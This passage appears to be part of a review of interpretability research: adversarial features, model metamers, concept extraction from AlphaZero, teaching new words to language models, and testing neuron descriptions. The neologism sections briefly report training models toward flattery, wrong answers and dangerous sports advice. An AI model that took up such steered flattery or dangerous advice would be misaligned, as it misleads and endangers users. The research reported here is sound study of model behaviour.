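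A different explanation is that the faint patterns are not single patterns at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an alteration can exploit the interference between features in superposition by activating many unrelated ones a little. If it activates feature i by δᵢ, and that feature's direction overlaps with the target's by εᵢ, the target's reading rises by

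Σ δᵢεᵢ

If 100 features are each activated by 0.1 and each overlap by 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, which is too little to notice, but the total is 1. The alteration would look like noise because it mixes traces of many things, though people might be able to name each of them. A new network could learn from this mixture if its own features overlapped in similar ways, and Gong and colleagues' findings on recurring interference suggest they might.

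Gorton and Lewis tested part of this in a toy model that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. More superposition generally made the model easier to fool, and training it on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In real image networks, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the networks were harder to fool, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because nobody can yet vary superposition in a real network. They also did not test their explanation of the relabelling result. The explanation depends on superposition being common in trained networks, which Cammarata disputes.

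The relabelling result extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the faint patterns reached 59% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a two-way test for pneumonia.

But the patterns became much less useful when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise, compressed them or changed their contrast. Accuracy fell to slightly above chance on every set except pneumonia. Networks trained to ignore faint patterns were less accurate on ordinary tissue images (76% compared with 89%) but more accurate on degraded ones (46% compared with 25%). Faint patterns are therefore useful for many kinds of image, but a network that relies on them may fail when the images change in ways that barely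 affect human recognition.

### Artefacts or real regularities

Buckner accepts that the faint patterns are more than memorised accidents and asks whether they are real properties of the world or artefacts of deep learning. Lens flare, for instance, is an artefact of the camera, caused by strong light scattering inside the lens. It can help predict where the sun is, but it isn't part of the scene. Similarly, a network might turn real differences between cats and dogs into patterns that exist only because of how it processes images.

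Buckner warns against calling the patterns artefacts just because they seem unnatural to people, and uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Before that date, every green emerald fits both "green" and "grue", yet people expect only "green" to apply afterwards. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that tends to pick out useful properties. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust the properties people notice, but not to reject those they miss. A network could start with a different measure of similarity and predict just as well.

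High accuracy does not show that the patterns are more than artefacts, because artefacts can also be good predictors. Agreement between networks does not show this either, because similar networks can produce similar artefacts. Better evidence would come from changing the networks or the test conditions. Ilyas and colleagues' networks still scored 55% and 44% on a newer set of test photographs for CIFAR-10, which suggests that their results were not due to a quirk of the original test set. But the faint patterns lost much of their value when Li and colleagues changed the training goal, as would be expected if the patterns were artefacts of one way of learning.

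The networks' failure on degraded medical images is less informative, because blurring removes real fine detail, such as the texture of fur or tissue, as well as any artefacts. Mouton and colleagues suggest testing on images from independent sources, which would show whether the patterns persist when the equipment changes.

### Matching stimuli that people cannot recognise

Adversarial examples look the same to people but get different answers from a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse case, in which two stimuli look or sound different to people but produce almost the same activations in a network. They call these stimuli model metamers, after colour metamers, which are physically different colours that look identical to people.

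To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at that stage matched. Later stages matched too, because they receive only what the chosen stage passes on. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same class as the original.

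People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the original image. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard image networks that the researchers tested first, and in networks trained without labels. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

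Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across 219 stages of the image networks, people and other networks generally recognised the same metamers best. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to each network rather than a general difference between people and machines. Training on adversarial examples made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though people still recognised late-stage ones less well than natural images.

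Metamers mainly show what a network doesn't respond to. If noise and a photograph of a dog produce the same activations in a network's late layers, those activations don't depend on much of what people need to recognize a dog. But this doesn't establish that the network detects a pattern in ordinary photographs of dogs that people don't see. If it does respond to something that other networks don't, the cause is more likely a quirk of its weights than a regularity that people have overlooked.

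Feather and colleagues deliberately left out the constraints that make optimised images look natural. When they added a penalty on fine detail, people recognised the metamers of a standard network more often. Feature visualisations of single units use similar constraints, so these visualisations may make the units look more human-like than they are.

### Which patterns networks share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked at ordinary photographs instead of altered or synthetic ones. They ran 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 vision networks and measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of pictures. For each network, this gave a large table of similarities, S, which they approximated with 50 dimensions:

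S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each picture belongs to it. Two pictures count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. The researchers then matched each dimension with its closest counterparts in the other networks and scored their agreement, corrected for chance.

People looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the pictures had a meaning, an appearance, both or neither in common. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% involved meaning, such as animals or food. Networks with more shared dimensions were better at predicting brain activity in macaques and people's judgements of similarity.

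The unshared dimensions contributed about as much to their own network's similarities as the shared ones did, so they were not simply noise. Networks may therefore group images in many ways that people cannot interpret, but most of these groupings seem to belong to one or a few networks. This weakens the idea that networks have in common a large number of patterns that people have no words for. Some of the uninterpretable dimensions may also be mixtures, because fitting a network's similarities into 50 dimensions can put leftover similarities that have little in common into the same dimension.

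This finding is consistent with the relabelling experiment, in which a second network learned patterns that people had not noticed, because people judged the dimensions only by their top pictures. If a dimension's top pictures all show dogs, people will say that it concerns dogs, even if the network recognises dogs partly by a faint texture that they did not see.

### From whole networks to one filter

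None of these experiments tested what a single unit detects. The relabelling experiment measured a network's final answers, the metamers matched the activations of whole stages, and the shared dimensions came from all the activations in a layer. Freiesleben interprets the relabelling result as a sign that networks learn some concepts that people do not use, but this is a claim about whole networks.

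A faint pattern can affect the final answer without being the main cause of any unit's response. Suppose it raises each of 256 activations by 0.01, and the next layer adds them with a weight of 1. The sum rises by 2.56, which could be enough to change the answer. But a unit that responds to wheels with an activation of 4 would still have wheels as its top examples, and "wheel" would still be a good label.

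Researchers would need more direct evidence to show that the filter for wheels, legs and paws detects a pattern people do not see. The pattern would have to occur in unaltered photographs of wheels and activate the filter when added to something unrelated, such as a picture of a wall. Finding a tiny alteration that stops the filter from responding to wheels would not be enough, because such alterations probably exist for most units in an ordinary network.

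Legs and paws would also have to contain the same pattern. If the filter responds to a different faint pattern in wheels, legs and paws, it is detecting a mixture of patterns rather than a shared one. Evidence that networks use imperceptible patterns is therefore compatible with both explanations, and only evidence that the three responses have the same cause would favour a shared pattern.

Filters are also harder to compare across copies of the network than final answers are. Crawford and colleagues could compare answers because every copy has outputs for the same classes. But a copy may have no filter that corresponds to the one for wheels, legs and paws. Mahner and colleagues avoided single units partly because units have no fixed counterparts in other networks. Researchers would first have to find a filter in the copy that responds to the same photographs.

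## Teaching people and models concepts that have no word

People may be able to learn a pattern that they have overlooked. Chess is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any person, and researchers can use puzzles with a known best move to check whether a player has learned something. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters without naming them.

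Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to chess players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found many human concepts in its activations, although it was trained without human games. Finding unfamiliar concepts is harder because researchers don't know in advance what they are.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, called a concept vector. This assumes that a weighted sum of activations can measure how strongly a concept is present.

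AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, with a network to judge the positions. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search. If a concept motivates the better plan, it should be more strongly present in the positions along that plan. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse one. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

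minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few units. The left side must exceed the right by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

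For example, a layer of three units might have activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 2, 2) and then (2, 1, 3) along the worse one. Subtracting the worse line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, −2). The vectors (0, −1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0) both score 1 on each difference, which meets a margin of 1. The solution is (0.5, 0, 0) because its absolute values have the smaller sum.

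Many vectors can separate one pair of lines. The researchers therefore added worse lines that branch off later in the game, each of which places further conditions on the vector. They did this partly to make a polysemantic vector less likely, since a direction can mix unrelated patterns just as a unit can.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors represented ideas that players already know, or applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, with chess ratings 75 points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the vectors in two ways.

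To test whether each vector's concept could be taught, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts whose training they plot, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play to reach.

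**Novelty.** The researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across grandmasters' games, uᵢʰ, and across AlphaZero's own games, uᵢᵃ. They then measured how well k directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Each term is the error left after choosing the best weights, βᵢ or γᵢ. A positive result means that AlphaZero's games account for the vector better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 initial concepts passed both filters.

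The novelty score measures how unusual a direction is in human games, not whether people know the idea. Players may understand a plan but seldom use it because it is too risky or takes too long to calculate. Schut and colleagues point out that people also play to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move. Another of their measurements has the same limitation. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. The extra directions may contain new concepts, but they could also reflect familiar concepts in unusual positions.

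### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, and all were current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two had the same set. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

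| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so any combination of eight rises, three ties and two falls that averages 0.85 has a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, so there is still evidence of an improvement, but it is weaker than the reported error implies.

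It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned the concepts, or only that the right answer in these puzzles tends to be a quiet, strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely for top players, who look for unobvious moves anyway. Their student networks give some reason to take it seriously, because students trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers could compare those students with others trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Testing each grandmaster on puzzles from an unstudied concept as well would have helped separate the two explanations. Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the scores.

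The puzzles suggest why the concepts are hard to name. In one, White's queen and rooks threaten an exposed king, and most players would keep attacking. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan but the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say it is difficult to label without oversimplifying.

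Another concept appears in two puzzles that look different. In the first, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would lose if the pawn had not moved. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

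Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what these two examples have in common. The wheels, legs and paws pose the same problem. Chess players know all the techniques involved, such as provoking a weakness or giving up material for a better position, and the novelty seems to lie in how AlphaZero combines them. The weighted sum defined by the concept vector is higher along AlphaZero's preferred line in both puzzles, but it can be high for different reasons, so the vector could still stand for a few separate techniques instead of a single idea.

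The study supports the conclusion that people can learn a concept that has no name. It doesn't show that the concepts are impossible to describe. Laina and colleagues tested written descriptions for groups of images, but nobody wrote descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts and tested whether players could use them to solve puzzles. The grandmasters also learned from more than examples alone, because AlphaZero's continuations showed them the purpose of each move. The study also doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the teachability filter discarded nearly all of them before any grandmaster saw a puzzle.

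### Human concepts that fade in deeper layers

Researchers can also look for places in a network where familiar concepts disappear, instead of extracting unfamiliar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its input is the board written as text, followed by a move, which it processes in 18 layers.

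Lomasov and colleagues used chess positions that experts had labeled with strategic concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a knight that pawns protect deep in enemy territory). They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present. In layers 2 and 5, the better probes classified about 70–85% of positions correctly. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" and that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

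The fall in accuracy does not establish this, because a probe can miss information that is there. In the paper's own results, one probe, based on logistic regression, uses only the activations at the move, while another uses the activations for the entire input, including the move. The second probe has at least as much information and could match the first exactly with the right weights, yet it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower on ordinary chess positions for all six concepts. The problem must therefore lie in fitting the probe, perhaps because there were too few labeled positions. The low scores in layer 15 could partly have the same cause, or the network could store the concepts there in a form that simple probes cannot read.

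The high scores in early layers may also have little to do with strategy. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board, and a probe that reads the activations at the move could recognise these from the move itself. Deeper layers turn those activations into an estimate for the move and no longer need to record which pawn moved where, so accuracy would fall even if the network used human concepts throughout. Similarly, a layer that has used control of the centre to evaluate a move can pass on the evaluation without the concept.

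Depth is also a poor measure of ability, because all 18 layers belong to the same finished network. To find out whether concepts become less human as play gets stronger, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger networks or follow one network through training. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through training and found that many human concepts became readable at about the time its knowledge of openings was growing fastest. At that stage, at least, the number of readable human concepts grew as play improved.

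Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Their most accurate type of probe, trained on ordinary chess, lost between 4 and 11 points on this variant. They take this as a sign that the network memorises configurations instead of understanding principles. If so, its concepts are narrow, but people don't necessarily lack those concepts. Failing to decode human concepts doesn't show what has replaced them. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, extracted particular concepts and tested whether others could use them.

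### Giving a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that people need new words for machine concepts, have also taught new words to a language model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* describes how they did this with Gemma 3, a small model from Google. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers added a word to the vocabulary, gave it the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate", and then adjusted only that embedding, so any new behaviour had to come from the new word.

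Each training example was a question followed by the request "Give me a ... answer", with the new word in the gap. It came with an answer that showed the concept and an ordinary answer that did not. Training made the first kind of answer more probable relative to the second. For a typical concept, the researchers used 700 questions with three answers each.

They then asked the model for synonyms or a description of the word, which they call self-verbalisation. The model had never seen a description of the word in training. For a word that produced wrong answers, it described them as lacking complete or meaningful content and compared them to "a digital shrug". Since a model may make up such a description, the researchers checked it by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. The score is the share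 of the gap that the replacement closes between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the replacement − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

The synonyms came directly from Gemma. For longer descriptions, the researchers asked it 12 questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed. Figures above 100 mean that the behaviour was stronger than in the training answers.

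| Concept | New word | Long description | Best of the top synonyms |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words on average, but this overstates how well Gemma could explain the words. Each of the 12 questions also asked for an answer that showed the behaviour, so the replies displayed it as well as describing it. Gemini could have recognised flattery, for example, from a flattering reply. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with the word "like".

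A description can also score high without capturing the same concept. The training answers for the "wrong" word were factually incorrect or badly flawed. The long description instead consisted of instructions to give random words or strings of characters, make spelling mistakes and avoid full sentences. It closed 127% of the gap because the test measured only how wrong the answers were, and nonsense counted as wrong.

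### The synonym "lack"

An early self-verbalisation experiment used a word for single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma produced a made-up explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed words such as "no", "lack" and "absence". Although "lack" seemed unrelated to brevity, adding "Give me a lack answer" after questions reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

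The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because people see no connection between them, yet they have similar effects on a model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's account of the discovery, adds that "lack" captured the style of the new word better than an explicit request for a single sentence. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu had three ingredients and the instruction to repeat.

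"Lack" closed about 65% of the gap in answer length, less than the 86% closed by "statement", a much more natural synonym. But oddness alone isn't enough to shorten answers, since "record", another synonym on Gemma's lists, had no effect. Gemini reacted similarly to "lack", so the association isn't peculiar to one model, although both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

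The claim that people do not share the association is untested. "Lack" seems a poor synonym for "brief", but nobody asked people to write a "lack answer". Some might well guess that such an answer should leave things out, and write something short. If so, people can see the link between the words once they have to act on it.

Later work has not always found such synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and got sensible synonyms such as "brief" and "succinct" for a word that produced short answers. For a word that produced child-friendly answers, the model sometimes made up words, including "poornessily". The researchers think these may have been attempts at the new word, which had appeared only in questions.

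### Concepts that already had names

The concepts in the table are all easy to describe, and the researchers produced the training answers by asking for them in plain English. The results show that a model can learn a word from examples and often describe it, but not that the word expresses something English could not. In the Mistral experiment, plain instructions closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers, compared with 95.5% for the new word. For child-friendly answers, plain instructions closed 85.7% of the gap, compared with 69.2% for the new word.

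One concept that Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma is harder to put into words. They trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. The word partly conveyed brevity, since many of the more probable answers in the training data were also short. The rest may be one quality that people have no word for or a collection of small ones. The plug-in tests did not cover this word, so they don't show whether a description could replace it.

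A word that changes a model's behaviour may still not help the model identify the concept it stands for. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether small models could use a new word to recognise a concept in a text and to tell which of two texts had more of it. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ... answer" failed in 11 of 12 runs, while words trained instead through questions about the concept, such as whether a text contained it, passed in 17 of 18. Similarly, a chick sorter may sort correctly without being able to explain how, though for the models this gap depended on the form of the training.

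In their main experiment, Africa and Holmes used new words as labels for unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. They first trained the word, then trained the model further on dangerous answers labelled with it. They compared the internal state the word produced in the model with the states produced by about 1,040 typed prompts. For the sports and finance tasks, none of the prompts, including the model's own synonyms for the word, produced a state close to the new word's.

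Ordinary language can describe what the word stands for, despite the word's distance from typed text. The researchers defined it through examples of dangerous advice, which two English words describe well. In two of the three models, the word had also been close to typed text before the further training, so the distance came largely from how the researchers trained the models, not from the concept. People may be able to describe what a model's state represents even if no text puts the model into that state.

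### Directions instead of single units

None of these experiments found a concept in a single unit. Schut and colleagues searched a late layer of AlphaZero that has 16,384 units, and a concept vector can combine any of them. The vector corresponds to a single unit only when all its other weights are zero. As with other directions, the vector's top-activating examples can differ from those of each unit it combines, so someone who inspected only one unit could miss the concept.

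The AlphaZero study therefore makes it more plausible that networks contain patterns people have not named, but it found these patterns in combinations of units. The filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws could be part of several such combinations, each representing one coherent idea.

New words are even less like filters, because a filter's activation is the network's response to an image, whereas researchers feed a new word's embedding into the model. The embedding's effects show how the model uses the word, not what any unit detects. The training examples also determine the word's meaning, even if they have nothing in common. Researchers could probably train a word for wheels, legs and paws, and the model might use it correctly even if the three shared no pattern.

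## How to test what a single unit responds to

A label implies which inputs will activate a unit, so researchers can test it on inputs that nobody used to write it. In one such test, the closed-loop test, someone describes what the unit's top-activating examples have in common. A second person or a program then makes new stimuli from the description alone, and the researchers measure how strongly the unit responds to them. If new pictures of "glossy dark spheres with a bright highlight" activate the unit about as strongly as the original examples, the description contains enough information to make stimuli that activate the unit.

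A weak response is harder to interpret, because the description may be wrong, but the pictures may also not match it, or may show the right thing at the wrong size or in the wrong place.

### Descriptions of neurons in the macaque brain

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran the closed-loop test on neurons from two areas of the macaque visual cortex. They studied 438 neurons in V1, an early area where neurons respond to edges and stripes, and 205 in V4, a later area where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

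A monkey can look at only so many pictures in a recording session. The researchers therefore used a digital twin, a neural network trained on the recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to any picture. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run 1.2 million photographs through the digital twin and select the 15 that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least.
2. Have a language model write a detailed caption for each selected photograph.
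3. Have the language model read the captions and describe what activates the neuron and what suppresses it.
4. Have an image generator make new pictures from each description.
5. Rotate, resize and shift each picture to find the version with the strongest predicted effect.

An activating description succeeded if its best picture produced a higher predicted response than 95% of the photographs. A suppressing description succeeded if its best picture produced a predicted response in the lowest 5%. The researchers tested suppression only in neurons whose resting activity was high enough to fall noticeably. As a control, they rotated, resized and shifted random photographs in the same way. The table shows how many neurons passed.

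| Area and type of description | Neurons | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| V1, activating | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, activating | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |

Pictures made from the activating descriptions also met a stricter threshold, the top 1%, for 80.6% of V1 neurons and 84.4% of V4 neurons. Random photographs did so for fewer than 1% of neurons in either area. For most of these neurons, a short text is enough to produce a picture that activates them strongly.

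But a description can pass this test and still leave out much of what activates a neuron. Suppose someone described the filter for wheels, legs and paws only as "wheels". Every picture made from that description would show a wheel and activate the filter, so the test would not reveal that the filter also responds to legs and paws. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that tests based on generated pictures generally favour labels that are too narrow. Many of the neurons could therefore respond to several unrelated patterns despite the 96% figure.

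The figure also excludes neurons whose responses the digital twin could not predict well. Only 52% of the recorded V4 neurons met the researchers' standard, so the successful activating descriptions cover about half of the recorded neurons. The excluded neurons may be harder to describe, or the recordings may have lacked information required to predict their responses.

Another concern is that the tools were trained on similar data. The photographs came from ImageNet, which overlapped heavily with the training data of the language model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twin, so all three may handle the same kinds of picture well. This overlap cannot explain the whole result, because random ImageNet photographs did much worse. But Lad and colleagues accept that their descriptions might fail on other kinds of image.

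### Predicted and recorded responses

The responses in the table are all predictions from the digital twin, because Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to monkeys. An error in the twin could therefore make a wrong description look right.

Predictions about which pictures activate a neuron have more support from live animals. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke et al. used a similar model to make pictures that it predicted would strongly activate particular neurons, then showed them to a monkey while recording from those neurons. The pictures activated the neurons more strongly than matched natural images did. But the test covered only 55 neurons, and the paper's reviewers asked whether the preferred pictures partly reflected the one network design the researchers used.

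Pictures predicted to suppress a neuron have been tested less. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, write that experiments have largely not explored whether such pictures really do so. They checked the predictions against existing recordings. For neurons with enough activity at rest, the test photograph with the lowest predicted response usually produced a response below the resting level. This supports the digital twin's predictions for ordinary photographs, but not necessarily for artificial pictures designed to suppress a neuron.

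### Whether the V1 shortfall is a limit of language

Suppressing descriptions worked for only 56.6% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse to capture properties such as the exact tilt or width of stripes. If so, the neurons for which the descriptions failed would be responding to definite patterns that words describe poorly.

The results for activating descriptions count against a general limit of this kind. V1 neurons also prefer stripes of a particular tilt and width, yet the activating descriptions worked for 96.1% of them. However, language may explain only part of this success, because a description could say "parallel stripes" and the search over rotations and sizes would then find the right tilt and width.

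The researchers used the same search for suppressing pictures, so a missing tilt or width is unlikely to be the only reason for the failures. Most failures were also not near misses, since relaxing the threshold from the lowest 5% to the lowest 10% raised the success rate only from 56.6% to 59.5%. Slightly inaccurate stripes would probably have produced more near misses.

Another explanation from Lad and colleagues is that a neuron can be suppressed in many ways, which one description may not cover. Karantzas and colleagues found that changes in a pattern's tilt, width, position or texture could suppress V1 neurons. A description that merges several of these changes may lead to a picture that shows none of them clearly. In that case, several separate descriptions might work.

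The image generator may also be the problem. It may draw "stripes tilted 40 degrees, three per degree of the visual field" badly, even though the description is short and precise. A simple graphics program could draw the stripes exactly. If those pictures suppressed the neurons, the failure would have come from the generator. Lad and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they say their experiments cannot separate the possible causes.

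People may have a concept of a pattern even if everyday English lacks words for it, and they can describe any pattern that they can specify with a few numbers. For example, neuroscientists have long described the patterns that activate V1 neurons with Gabor functions, which are formulas for a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. The usual models based on these formulas do not predict the suppressing pictures that Karantzas and colleagues found, so suppression may need a different formula.

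### Automated labels for language models

Labelling every unit of a large network by hand would take too long, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to label every unit of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 was given texts marked with a unit's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the unit responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations, and the researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

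Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* suggests that some of the unexplained units may represent single concepts that people do not understand or have words for, while others may respond to many distinct concepts. The scores do not show which kind a given unit is. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people, so some probably scored poorly only because GPT-4 had missed something.

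High scores were unreliable too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the network. They made new sentences that fitted each explanation and also looked for other sentences that activated the unit. This gave two measures:

precision = inputs that fit the label and activate the unit / all inputs that fit the label

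recall = inputs that fit the label and activate the unit / all inputs that activate the unit

The labels' average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. About a third of the inputs that fitted a label did not activate the unit, and the label covered only half of the inputs that did. One unit labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but did respond to "Philadelphia". The scores may be low partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response.

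The original scores did not reflect these errors because GPT-4 was tested on only ten texts per unit, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

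Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these units for the concepts in their labels. To test a unit labelled "years", for example, researchers can give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is", replace the unit's activation with the one it has when the prompt names a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the model used the units for the labelled concepts.

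### How to score a label

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring labels using two simple checks. They started with a correct label and a record of the inputs it fitted. In the first check, they randomly removed half of the inputs from the record, as if the label were too narrow. In the second, they added random inputs to double the record's length, as if the label were too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases.

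Only five measures passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall alone failed completely, because broadening a label never lowers its recall. Checking a label against the inputs that activate a unit most measures only recall, so the label "animal" would pass for a unit that responds only to dogs. Precision has the opposite fault and gives a perfect score to "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.

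The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. Correlation detected the extra inputs 99.9% of the time with a representative sample, but only 60% of the time when half of the sample came from the inputs that produced the strongest responses, as in OpenAI's test.

These checks can show that "wheel" is too narrow a label for a filter that also responds to legs and paws, but not whether a complete label describes a single pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues allow a concept to be a combination such as "water or river", so a label that lists everything that activates a unit can get a perfect score.

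### Labels that improve through repeated tests

Newer methods use the closed-loop test both to find labels and to check them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that match the unit well and five chosen at random. A language model is given the strength of the unit's response to each name and proposes a new label. An image generator then makes five pictures of what the label describes, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader label based on the three highest-scoring ones.

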